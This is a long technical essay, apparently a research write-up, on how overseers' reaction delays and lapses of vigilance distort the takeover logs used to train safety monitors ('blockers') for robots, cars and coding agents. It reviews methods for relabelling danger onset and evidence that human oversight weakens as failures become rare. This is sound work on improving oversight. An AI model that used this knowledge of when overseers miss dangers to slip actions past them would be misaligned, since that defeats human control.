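Estimates of how much an alarm helps differ widely. In experiments that directly compared takeovers with and without an alarm, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers with an alarm were 0.58 seconds faster on average. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alarms with takeover times 64.7% shorter, which would mean that drivers without an alarm take nearly three times as long. These comparisons may understate how late people take over without an alarm, because participants in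 takeover experiments generally expect to have to take over.

Real cars may also warn drivers too late to help. In road tests, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) found that two cars gave warnings an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. Both times are shorter than the shortest average in Zhang and colleagues' collection, so drivers of these cars have to notice the drift themselves.

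### Failures without an alarm

Experiments on silent failures, in which the automation goes wrong without warning, come closest to an overseer's task. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had twenty people supervise a simulated car on a bend. In each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error at a moment the researchers chose, so they knew the onset exactly. The size of the error determined how long the car would take to leave the lane if nobody acted. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

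If *M* is the time from the failure to leaving the lane, the average time left at takeover was 0.33 + 0.36*M* seconds. Subtracting this from *M* gives an average delay of 0.64*M* − 0.33 seconds, or for three of the failures they tested:

| Time from failure to leaving the lane | Average delay | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |

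The same people were about one second late for an abrupt failure and four seconds late for a gradual one, so no single number describes their delay. Using a separate number for each overseer would not solve this either, because about 61% of the unexplained variation in timing came from differences between the same person's responses, and about 35% from differences between people.

Mole and colleagues regard their estimates of risk as a best case because there was no traffic and participants saw a failure in every trial, up to 192 times. Their model predicts that the car would leave the lane in about one failure in a hundred, and more often if the failure is abrupt. If surprise added one second to the delay, the car would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures on two typical British bends. An earlier experiment gives some support for this higher estimate: 75% of participants could not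 keep the car in its lane when automation switched off without warning, according to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021).

An average delay also leaves out hazards that people never respond to. *REACT* (2025) measured how long drivers took to brake, unprompted, after another vehicle began a dangerous manoeuvre. They braked after 2.7 seconds when following a car and 0.6 seconds when a car cut in, but they missed 25% of the hazards. The false alarm rate was also 25%. Both percentages are rough because there were only 16 trials.

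These driving figures may not hold for robot arms. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders says only that other robotics tasks "might be similar" to driving in how hard it is to intervene in time. A slow-moving arm gives its operator more time than a car does, but if operators behave like Mole and colleagues' participants, they will use up more than half of the extra time before they intervene.

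### Waiting on purpose

Drivers sometimes choose to delay a takeover. Zhang and colleagues draw on an older distinction between a driver's ability to respond quickly and the motivation to do so. Drivers with more time before a collision took 1.35 seconds longer to take over, which the researchers attribute to drivers first checking their mirrors or adjusting their posture. Although reactions slow with age, they found no clear effect of age on takeover times, and they suggest that these times may largely reflect motivation.

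Zhu and colleagues' expert made this kind of choice by sometimes waiting to see whether the agent would recover. Suppose an overseer sees a robot drifting half a second after onset and understands the problem at one second, but gives it until three seconds to correct itself. The three-second delay then includes two seconds of deliberate waiting, when the overseer could have intervened but judged it unnecessary. "Safe" labels from those two seconds reflect the overseer's threshold for intervening, while those from the first second reflect only the time a person needs to notice and understand the problem.

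The log makes waiting look worse than it is, because an overseer who waits takes over only if the robot doesn't recover. To judge whether waiting was reasonable, an engineer also has to count the times the overseer noticed a problem and the robot recovered without help.

A long delay in a mild situation doesn't prove that the overseer chose to wait. Mole and colleagues suggest that people may add up small errors over time and respond once the total is large enough. A gradual fault would take longer to reach that total, even if the overseer never consciously decided to hold back. One way to tell the difference is to have people think aloud as they watch. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors do this while supervising a car in real traffic jams. If an overseer says "it's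 drifting, let's see", the remark shows when they noticed the drift and when they decided to wait, though talking may itself change how closely people watch.

### Trust and the growth of delay

Zhu and colleagues expect overseers to come to trust a policy as it improves. If so, overseers may intervene later because they assume that a small error will correct itself. A delay measured in the first week of training could therefore underestimate the delay in labels collected in the tenth week.

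The direct evidence for this is weak. Dixit and colleagues found that reaction times rose with the number of autonomous miles a company had driven, and attributed the increase to trust. The correlations were 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either company's reaction times. They used the company's total mileage rather than each driver's experience, and the cars, routes and kinds of failure may also have changed as mileage grew. Their data also include responses to alarms, where trust has less opportunity to delay drivers in noticing a problem.

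Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers chose to take over more often in months when the system switched itself off more often (a correlation of 0.73). They interpret this as a loss of trust. A simpler explanation is that a worse system gives drivers more reasons to take over.

Experiments on expectation better support the inference that the delay grows as failures become rare. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, people took over about one second faster the second time than the first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. These comparisons hold the other conditions fixed, so they show that expecting a takeover shortens the delay, although practice also helps on a second trial.

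The number of interventions can't show whether trust has slowed an overseer. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Learning from Disengagements*, studied 25 trainee remote drivers in Las Vegas, each overseen by a safety driver in the car. Interventions became much less frequent over a trainee's first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy attribute to learning. They are probably right, but the same decline would appear if safety drivers came to trust the trainees and let more errors pass. Only measuring the delay or counting errors independently could distinguish these explanations.

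### Ways to find the onset

The most direct way to measure delay is to stage faults. An engineer introduces a steering error or a wrong movement at a known time, in simulation or under controlled conditions, and records when the overseer responds. If individual delays have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, 100 independent faults are enough to estimate the average to within about 0.3 seconds. Measuring the slowest responses takes more data, since 100 faults provide only five examples of the slowest 5%.

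Delay measurements from staged faults have to include the faults nobody answers. Zhang and colleagues warn that studies often leave these out of the average, which makes people look faster than they are. Suppose overseers answer 80 of 100 faults after two seconds on average and ignore the other 20 for the full ten seconds each fault lasts. Reporting a delay of two seconds would be misleading. Counting the 20 as "more than ten seconds" and reporting the median and other percentiles is better, because percentiles don't require an exact delay for every fault.

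Staging many faults also teaches overseers to expect them. Each person's first surprise fault is the most realistic, but it yields only one measurement. Spreading the faults over weeks of ordinary work takes longer but makes overseers less likely to expect them, and repeating the test shows whether the delay is growing. The staged faults should also vary in how quickly they become dangerous, because this strongly affected the delay in Mole and colleagues' experiment.

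Engineers can replay past takeovers in simulation. Schwall and colleagues did this to see whether a car would have hit anything without the takeover. Google had earlier done the same for 69 takeovers, and Dixit and colleagues report that 13 would have ended in a collision. An engineer can extend the method by moving the takeover earlier or later to find the last moment at which it still prevents harm. This gives the deadline for acting, which is useful for judging a blocker, but it doesn't give the onset. A simulator can predict a collision before any person could have seen a sign of it, so using the time of that prediction as the onset would overstate the delay. The result also depends on how well the simulation predicts other people's reactions.

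Gaze and foot-movement records help divide the delay into parts. If a driver looks at a pedestrian at 0.6 seconds, moves a foot over the brake at 1.1 and presses it at 2.4, much of the delay came after the driver was ready to act. That suggests deliberate waiting, though the driver may still have been working out what the pedestrian would do. A driver may also look at something without understanding it. These records don't contain the onset, so it has to be determined by another method.

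The cheapest method is to have reviewers watch the recording afterwards and mark when the danger became recognisable. Hans and Adamy used video to classify the causes of 183 interventions, but they did not measure the delays. Reviewers who know that a takeover is coming will tend to see warning signs that no overseer could have recognised at the time. To limit this, the engineer can cut the clips off at different points, mix in uneventful ones, and ask reviewers whether an intervention is needed yet. Two people should mark the same clips to show how much their judgements differ. If they place the onset a second apart, a measured delay of half a second is too small to be reliable.

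The moment of greatest danger would be easier to mark than the onset, but it can come after the takeover. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Treating the lowest time to collision as the onset would therefore often give a negative delay.

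When a car is following another, a model of human driving could suggest the onset automatically. Wang and Zhou fitted such a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then compared it with how the automation had behaved beforehand. Takeovers were more likely when the car closed in faster than the model predicted. A reviewer could use the start of that difference as a first guess at the onset. It would only be a guess, because adding the difference to Wang and Zhou's other measurements barely improved the prediction of takeovers. The score for ranking moments by how likely a takeover was rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

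## Moving the danger label back to where the danger began

An engineer who knows roughly how late overseers are can start each danger label some time before the takeover. Choosing how far back to go is hard because the delay varies and the log doesn't show when the danger began. Researchers developed most of the existing methods to train policies, but these methods also have to identify which moments before a takeover were bad, which is necessary for training a blocker too.

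### A fixed window

The simplest correction marks a fixed number of steps before every takeover as bad. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, start from an overseer who leaves the robot alone while it does well enough and takes over as soon as it stops doing so. On that assumption, every quiet stretch is evidence of acceptable behaviour. The software then learns a score for each pair of state and action, where a higher score is worse, under three requirements:

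- Steps far from any takeover must score at or below a fixed level.
- Steps in the window just before a takeover must score above it.
- While the overseer is steering, the overseer's action must score lower than every alternative.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size, and the robot always picks the action with the lowest score. The first two requirements together define a blocker whose cut-off is the fixed level. Spencer and colleagues prove that a robot can learn from those two alone, which would suit an overseer who has only an emergency stop.

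They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to take a sharp right turn. They set the window to 15 steps, or about 3 metres, because the car planned 15 steps ahead, and a bad state had usually been in its plan for that long before the car reached it. The overseer's reaction time was much shorter, so it hardly affected the choice. The car stopped colliding after 311 steps of human steering. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the overseer's steering, needed 223 steps, but its final policy weaved and its steering was about 60% jerkier. The labels before takeovers therefore improved the driving but didn't reduce the overseer's work.

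This test was favourable because Spencer and colleagues had trained the overseer to intervene at about the same level of danger every time. In a separate racing simulation, they used a neural network overseer that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. Some bad states therefore counted as good and vice versa, and the learner's performance stopped improving early.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, also used a window of 15 steps, but they based it on reaction time. Their operator took about two seconds to respond to a robot arm's mistakes, and the arm performed roughly 15 actions in that time. Their system, Sirius, leaves these steps out of training instead of marking them bad. It trains a policy by imitation and gives each step a weight that depends on its class:

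weight = desired share of the class ÷ actual share of the class

The method weights the operator's corrections to count for half of the training data, so if they make up 10% of the data, each correction counts five times. It gives the 15 steps before a takeover zero weight. When Liu and colleagues treated those steps as ordinary robot behaviour instead, the policy did worse on both simulated tasks. Only one operator supervised each task, and the researchers warn that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

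Zero weight would also work for a blocker. It removes the wrong "safe" labels without labelling every step in the window as dangerous. But the blocker then gets no examples from the first seconds of a hazard, when acting would be most useful. It would have to generalise from later moments, which may look quite different.

Labeling a fixed window before each takeover as dangerous assumes that drivers always take the same time to respond. In Mole and colleagues' study, drivers took an average of 1.1 seconds to respond to an abrupt steering failure and 4.2 seconds to respond to a gradual one. At these average delays, a two-second window would mark the last 0.9 seconds of normal driving before an abrupt failure as dangerous, and the first 2.2 seconds of a gradual failure as safe.

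### Labels between zero and one

One way to handle variable delays is to use their whole distribution. TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, does this when a person trains an agent by signalling approval or disapproval. The signal comes a little after the behaviour that prompted it, so TAMER divides the credit or blame among the recent steps. Each step's share is the probability that the person was reacting to it.

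A blocker needs a slightly different calculation. TAMER looks for the step that prompted the reaction, but a danger continues from its onset until the takeover, and every moment in between should count as dangerous. The label for a moment *x* seconds before the takeover should therefore be the probability that the danger had already begun:

label = share of delays that are at least *x* seconds long

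Suppose an engineer stages faults and records 100 takeovers, 20 within one second of the fault's onset, 50 between one and two seconds after it, and 30 between two and three. A moment one second before a takeover then gets the label 0.8, because in 80 of the 100 cases the fault had already begun by then. A moment two seconds before gets 0.3, and a moment three seconds before gets 0. Training can use these labels directly. A moment labelled 0.8 adds −0.8 ln(score) − 0.2 ln(1 − score) to the total loss, which is smallest when the score is 0.8.

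These labels are right on average but can be wrong for every kind of hazard. If people take over quickly after abrupt failures and slowly after gradual ones, the pooled distribution of delays puts the onset too early for the abrupt failures and too late for the gradual ones. Separate distributions would fix this, but someone would have to sort the takeovers by how quickly the danger developed.

Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, correct the recorded actions instead of the danger labels. They assume that the overseer takes over an unknown number of steps after the chance of a catastrophe exceeded a limit. Their first remedy, backtracking, keeps a queue of the latest steps. When the overseer takes over, the software replaces the actions in the queue with values between the robot's action at the start of the queue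 and the overseer's correction. If a car was steering straight four steps ago and the overseer now steers 0.8 to the left, evenly spaced values for the three steps in between would be 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The policy then learns to begin the correction earlier and more gently than the overseer did.

Backtracking assumes that the robot's action at the start of the queue was right. If the danger began earlier, the software starts from a wrong action. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is a heuristic. For a blocker, the equivalent would be a danger label that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the length of the queue, which assumes that every delay up to that length is equally common.

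The other remedy splits the policy into two networks. The upper network predicts where the car should be a few steps from now, and the lower network chooses the steering and braking to get there. The upper network learns from the positions the car actually reached. If the overseer takes over late, the record includes several bad actions, but the car is probably back on course shortly after the takeover, so the position it reached is still a good target.

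In a driving simulator, Bi and colleagues tried targets from 0.25 to 3.75 seconds ahead, and 1.25 seconds worked best. At shorter horizons, the policy was as reactive as one without targets, and at longer horizons, the lower network couldn't learn to follow the targets. The car went furthest without a takeover when they combined both remedies. But the second remedy depends on the overseer's correction undoing the effects of the delay. If a late takeover ends in a collision, the place the car reached is a bad target.

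### Predicting takeovers from planned actions

An engineer can also leave the label at the takeover and train a network to predict takeovers in advance. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) did this in *LaND* with a small wheeled robot on pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and disengaged the autonomous mode when it hit an obstacle, drove into the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do so. The robot drove 17.4 km in six hours, with 1,926 disengagements, and the data was saved as 34,800 points half a metre apart.

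The network receives the current camera image and a sequence of actions that the robot might take next. For each future step in the sequence, it returns the probability that the overseer will have disengaged the robot by then. If an image and a series of left turns tend to precede a disengagement, the network learns to predict it several steps ahead, so nobody has to decide which earlier steps caused it. When the robot drives, it evaluates thousands of candidate sequences, picks the one with the lowest total probability of disengagement, carries out the first action and plans again.

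Disengagements were a small part of the data, so Kahn and colleagues filled half of each training batch with sequences that ended in one. Near a disengagement, the record was too short for a whole sequence, so they added random actions and labelled the extra steps "disengaged", assuming that nothing the robot did after that point would have helped.

On 2.3 km of unfamiliar pavement, the robot drove an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements with LaND, 13.4 metres with a policy that imitated the recorded driving, and 2.0 metres with one trained by reinforcement learning. For the imitation policy, the researchers discarded all data within 2 metres of a disengagement, which is equivalent to giving a fixed window zero weight. LaND used that data and went 6.5 times as far, but it also planned ahead and the imitation policy did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discarding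 the data.

The overseer's delay mattered less because the robot was slow. It covered 17.4 km in six hours, an average of 0.8 metres per second, so an overseer who reacted one second late moved the label by fewer than two data points. At the same spacing, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would pass 30 data points in that second. The method can only connect an action to a disengagement that comes within the planned sequence, so if the delay is longer than the sequence, the action that caused the trouble looks safe.

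The network also needs variety in its data. To learn that turning left at a parked bicycle leads to a disengagement and turning right doesn't, it needs examples of both turns in similar places. Kahn and colleagues had some variety because they collected data with several control policies. A log from a single, consistent policy contains few such contrasts, so the network may learn that the place itself is dangerous. A blocker that relied on that network would stop the robot there whatever the robot planned to do.

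### Asking overseers how late they were

Overseers often know afterwards that they took over late, even if they can't say by how many seconds. Zhu and colleagues use that knowledge in their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions. The method uses the model of the overseer mentioned earlier, in which each action has a score for how bad it was, and the overseer takes over when the total score over a recent window exceeds a threshold.

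Suppose the window is 30 steps long and a car drifts out of its lane at a cost of 0.1 per step. An overseer with a threshold of 1 takes over at the 11th step, and one with a threshold of 2 takes over at the 21st. An overseer with a threshold of 4 never reacts to the drift, because older errors drop out of the window and the total never exceeds 3. All three would respond at once to a single action that cost 5. The model therefore produces long delays for gradual faults and short ones for abrupt faults, as in Mole and colleagues' experiment.

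After each takeover, the expert grades how far things had gone. The four grades serve as estimates of the threshold:

| Grade | State of affairs at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | A minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small deviation |
| 2 | A mistake that would lead to a crash within 10 steps, a substantial slowdown, or a missed chance to complete the task |
| 3 | A critical state that would end the run without immediate action |
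| 4 | The car has crashed, or the expert took over too late to save the run |

The software uses the grades to compare stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover at grade 3 must have been worse than 3. A quiet stretch, meaning one without a takeover, must have been no worse than 2 if the overseer's threshold was 2, so the first stretch was worse. If the takeover had been at grade 1, the software would not compare them, because both stretches might have been worse than 1. It compares a takeover with a quiet stretch only if the threshold for the takeover is at least as high as the threshold for the quiet stretch.

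A neural network then learns a cost for every state and action. If the costs in stretch *i* add up to *Cᵢ* and those in stretch *j* to *Cⱼ*, the predicted probability that *i* was worse is

P(*i* worse than *j*) = exp(*Cᵢ*) / (exp(*Cᵢ*) + exp(*Cⱼ*))

Training adjusts the costs so that these predictions match the comparisons. No label marks which steps in a stretch were to blame. But if cars often change lanes without a takeover following, a high cost for lane changes would make many quiet stretches look bad, so training has to assign the cost to something else. The method can therefore place the start of the danger well before the takeover without marking everything in between as dangerous.

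Comparisons alone don't fully determine the costs. For example, adding the same amount to the cost of every step changes no comparison between stretches of equal length. Zhu and colleagues add a second loss that uses the expert's own actions. The software takes an action that the expert performed, changes it by a random amount, and trains the network to output the size of that change as the cost. The cost is then close to zero for the expert's action and rises as actions get further from it. Finally, a policy learns to imitate the expert where the expert steered and to keep the learned cost low everywhere else.

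People supervised a simulated car in three driving tasks. The table gives the share of runs that ended early because the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Method | Highway | Roundabout | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 36% | 45% |
| Fixed window, after Spencer and colleagues | 100% | 30% | 44% |
| People compare pairs of stretches directly | 83% | 32% | 46% |
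| Learning from Delayed Interventions | 34% | 24% | 40% |

The advantage is large in the highway task but much smaller in the other two, and at the intersection it is about one standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the amount of data. The highway task had more than 2,200 takeovers, and the others had around 800 and 1,000.

Some of the highway gain came from sources other than the grades. The researchers also recorded runs with nobody supervising, and automatically gave every crash in them grade 4. Leaving out these extra runs raised the share of the trained policy's runs that ended early from 34% to 50%. Removing the loss on expert actions raised it to 99%, so the comparisons were useless by themselves. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the expert's grades with the target threshold they had set in advance for each run, the share rose to 58%. Asking people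 for grades afterwards therefore helped, although even the preset targets gave a better result than HG-DAgger.

The fixed window's failure on every highway run conflicts with Spencer and colleagues' claim that a badly chosen window only makes their method gradually more like HG-DAgger. Zhu and colleagues first tried marking the last 5 steps before each takeover as bad and everything else as good, then marking the last 30 as bad, and both did poorly. For the comparison, they counted only steps outside the 30-step window as good, and the resulting car was the fastest of all. They think the learned cost was too optimistic because late takeovers had left many dangerous steps among those labeled good. The window did better than HG-DAgger at the roundabout, so it isn't always harmful. But Spencer and colleagues' claim seems to hold only for prompt and consistent overseers like theirs.

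The model uses one threshold to represent both lateness and tolerance. An overseer who was looking at a phone and one who watched closely but chose to wait may both take over at grade 3. This doesn't harm comparisons that involve takeovers, because a lot of error had built up in both cases, but it matters for stretches without a takeover. If a tolerant but attentive overseer did nothing, the error probably stayed below that person's threshold, whereas a distracted overseer may have missed an error of any size that happened to correct itself. The method treats both cases as proof that little error had built up, and nobody corrects this mistake because experts grade only their takeovers.

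Zhu and colleagues also don't report how many people supplied the takeovers and grades. If it was one person, the experiments can't show whether two people would give the same situation the same grade, and comparisons between their runs depend on that. The grades also mix safety with efficiency. Grade 2 includes slowing down and missing a chance to finish, so a blocker that used the learned cost as its score would stop some actions that are merely inefficient. It would also penalise any departure from the expert's steering, even one that takes the car further from danger.

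A second experiment used a simulated humanoid body, which is too hard for people to control. A program took the overseer's place and intervened when the accumulated difference between the policy's actions and an expert policy's actions was too large. With training sets of equal size, HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4165 with short delays, 3714 with average delays and 3343 with long delays. Since the program never gets distracted or tired, this shows that delay alone can make a policy worse. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports a similar test of delay for two methods based on reinforcement learning.

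Learning from Delayed Interventions scored 3863 with long delays, recovering a little under two thirds of what HG-DAgger lost. The method that uses direct comparisons scored 3739 without any grades, and the standard deviations are around 300, so the grades may have contributed little. The simulated overseer also followed the rule of accumulated error that the method assumes, which a real overseer who looks away for three seconds doesn't follow.

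### Searching a recording for the onset

If a recording exists, someone can look for the onset directly. Checking every frame is slow, but *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to label a long run with a handful of questions. The paper deals with irreversible states, where a robot can't continue without help, such as after its arm has pushed an object off the table. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a run has at most one point where the label changes, and binary search can find it. The software first requests a label for the middle of the run. If that state is reversible, any change comes later, so the software next requests a label for the middle of the second half. Otherwise, it requests one for the middle of the first half. It keeps halving the remaining section in this way until it locates the change.

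In a simulated maze, about 3,260 questions were enough to label 200,000 states. For a minute of video at ten frames a second, or 600 frames, binary search needs at most ten questions to find the change. The classifier that Xie and colleagues trained on these labels marked the route to the goal as reversible and the rest of the maze as irreversible, including places the agent could have returned from. They point out that this helped their agent by keeping it on the route. In a blocker, the same mistake would cause false alarms whenever the system had a good reason to go another way.

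An engineer could use the same search to find the onset of danger, asking a reviewer at each chosen frame whether the danger has begun. But danger can come and go, unlike irreversibility. If a car drifts towards a cyclist, moves away and drifts back, the search may end at either drift, and it will label everything after that point dangerous and everything before it safe. Also, if the reviewer overlooks a subtle danger at the first question, that one mistake makes the search discard the half of the recording that contains the onset. Asking two people the early questions would reduce this risk, since those answers determine the labels of the most frames.

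Hindsight is also a bigger problem here than with ordinary clips, because after every "yes" the reviewer moves to an earlier frame already knowing what comes next. Giving each question to a different person would help.

Binary search is better suited to finding the deadline, the last moment at which a takeover still prevents the harm, than the onset of the danger. If a takeover at one moment works, an earlier one usually works too, so the outcome normally changes only once, and binary search can find that change with fewer simulated replays. The danger label still has to start some time before the deadline.

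A network can also try to identify the dangerous moments from a single label for each run. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) trains a network to give every step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the whole run was safe. A run whose four steps have the factors 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.2 gets a probability of 0.18, mostly because of the last step. Training compares only the product with the run's label, but over thousands of runs, the network learns which steps tend to distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. Since no factor can exceed 1, a safe later step can never offset a dangerous earlier one.

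This would be convenient for takeover records, where it is easy to establish that the overseer intervened during a run. Robots trained with these factors stayed within the safety limit on average in all 12 simulated tasks that Low and Kumar tried. But a script supplied the labels, marking a run unsafe once it had more than 25 bad steps. The network correctly gave little blame to long stretches without bad steps. Within unsafe runs, however, it typically gave the most blame to the five steps just after the run crossed the limit, although the earlier bad steps had contributed just as much.

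The script behaves like the overseer in Zhu and colleagues' model, who tolerates errors until they add up to a threshold, and the network found the point where that threshold was reached. On real takeover records, it would probably attribute the takeover mostly to the steps close to it, and so reproduce the delay that the engineer wants to remove. *Learning from Delayed Interventions* has some protection against this because the expert's actions provide a separate standard for each step. The run labels in *TRACES* provide no such standard.

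### Choosing a window

Most engineers will still begin with a fixed window, because it needs only one number. The best length depends on the distribution of delays and on which mistake is worse. Let *m* be the damage from labelling a dangerous moment safe, and *h* the damage from labelling a harmless moment dangerous. If the probability that the danger had already begun is *q*, a "safe" label does expected damage of *mq*, and a "dangerous" label does *h*(1 − *q*). The "dangerous" label is better when

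*q* > *h* / (*h* + *m*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the window should reach back to the median delay. If a missed danger is four times as bad, the limit for *q* is 0.2, so the window should cover all but the longest fifth of delays. In the example with 100 takeovers, these windows are 1.6 and 2.3 seconds long, assuming the delays are spread evenly within each second. Staged faults that nobody answered don't count here because a window can only apply to a takeover that happened, though they do matter when measuring how attentive overseers are.

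The value of *h* depends on what the harmless steps look like. If nearly all of them show the same kind of place, as in the doorway example, *h* is much larger than one would expect from the count of wrong labels. Looking through a few dozen of the frames that a longer window would add is a quick way to check.

A window that is too short can still provide most of the benefit. In the ten-decisions-a-second example, the overseer took over at 1.5 seconds and the blocker had to act before 2.0. A one-second window moves the start of the label to 0.5 seconds, which triples the time to spare from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds without mislabelling any harmless steps. Extending the window by another half second would add less time and be more likely to mislabel harmless steps, because some overseers will have reacted faster than average. A short window fails only if the label still starts after the blocker's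 deadline, which can happen when the overseer takes over too late for stopping to prevent the harm.

Frequent takeovers also limit how long the window can be. In LaND's data, a disengagement came every 9 metres on average, so a 3-metre window would have marked about a third of the record as dangerous. When two takeovers are close together, a long window can run back into the period when the overseer was steering and label the overseer's recovery as dangerous. The window should therefore reach back no further than the point where the overseer last handed back control.

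If the delays vary too much for any single length, the engineer can use two. The engineer labels steps "dangerous" if they fall within nearly all of the measured delays and "safe" if they are further back than nearly all of them, and leaves the steps in between out of the blocker's training. With the 100 takeovers above, the last half second before each takeover might be "dangerous" and anything three seconds or more before it "safe". This avoids most wrong labels of both kinds but discards much of the early part of each hazard, so it makes sense only if the remaining examples include some early warnings. Labels between 0 and 1 keep that part and let the engineer postpone the choice between misses and false alarms until setting the cut-off.

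Whichever method the engineer picks, staged faults test the window better than held-out takeovers, which come as late as the takeovers in the training data. The engineer can train one blocker for each of several window lengths, run them all on faults that none trained on, and record how early each acts and how often it stops the system when nothing is wrong. If lengthening the window from two seconds to three doubles the blocker's false alarms without making it act earlier, two seconds is enough.

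## Keeping lapses of attention out of the labels

Moving a danger label back in time only works if the overseer took over. If the overseer never noticed a danger, it stays labeled "safe" throughout.

How much a "safe" label is worth depends on how well the overseer was watching. Suppose that 2% of the moments in some situation are dangerous and that the overseer never intervenes needlessly. If the overseer catches 90% of dangers, the chance that a moment without an intervention was dangerous is

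0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98) = 0.2%

If the overseer catches only 20% of dangers, the chance is 1.6%. If the overseer is asleep, the chance stays at 2%, so the label carries no information. The log shows the same "safe" label for all three overseers.

### How detection falls during a shift

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth began to study in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in short, equal steps, and responded whenever it made a step of double length. According to *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task*, their performance declined after 30 minutes.

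*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of experiments that followed and considers three explanations for the decline. People may become worse at telling targets from everything else. They may raise their threshold and respond only to stronger evidence. Or they may stop attending for a while, by looking away or daydreaming. A higher threshold is the most consistent finding. One likely reason is that people at first overestimate how common targets are and respond less often as they learn the true rate. The evidence that people become worse at telling targets from everything else is more disputed. A reanalysis of one large dataset attributed the apparent loss to lapses of attention.

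These explanations have different consequences for a blocker. An overseer whose threshold has risen will miss mild or ambiguous dangers but still catch glaring ones, so the labels may rank situations correctly. A daydreaming overseer misses both kinds. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these cases, and *Beyond detection rate* recommends analysing false alarms as well. But false alarms also become rarer during a lapse, because the overseer isn't responding to anything. A better test is to vary how obvious the danger is, as one study in Klein and Feltmate's review did with signal strength. If overseers late in a shift still catch every glaring fault and miss only faint ones, lapses are not the main problem.

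### Why rare dangers suffer most

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and co-authors cut the share of search pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. In this kind of search, the picture usually stays on the screen until the person answers, so the targets were not too brief to see. Later studies found the same effect in searching baggage scans and mammograms and in detecting driving hazards. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and 50% of trials and attributed misses of rare targets mostly to mind wandering.

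Automation is usually right, which gives its overseers another reason to relax. Psychologists call the resulting lack of monitoring complacency. In one experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Drivers of partly automated cars also have very little to do on a monotonous highway, and *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) links this to declining vigilance.

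Together, these effects concentrate the overseer's misses among the dangers that a blocker most needs to learn. Suppose a new delivery robot often drifts off the pavement and occasionally fails to stop for a van reversing out of a driveway. In the first month, the overseer is alert and catches 90% of both dangers. The engineers then retrain the policy, which stops the drifting. Dangers now occur once every three days instead of seven times a day, and the overseer catches only 40% of them.

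| | Drifts: dangers | Drifts: caught | Vans: dangers | Vans: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 200 | 180 | 10 | 9 |
| Next nine months | 0 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Total | 200 | 180 (90%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |

A blocker that learns these rates will score a drift at 0.90 and a van at 0.45, so it gives its highest score to the danger that no longer occurs. Collecting another nine months of data with the same overseer makes this slightly worse, because the score for vans falls to 0.43.

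The numbers are invented, and none of these studies followed an overseer while a learning robot improved. There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, but how much detection drops in any given job is unknown until someone measures it.

Supervisors of coding agents, which write and run software, also miss more dangerous requests later in a session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, although most requests are probably harmless. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session was a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it came early in the session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less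 careful than usual. Labels taken from their decisions would mark a dangerous command "safe" about six times in seven.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives an unusually complete record of an inattentive overseer.

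The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact, towards where she kept her phone, and looked up with about 1 second left. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and prevent the crash.

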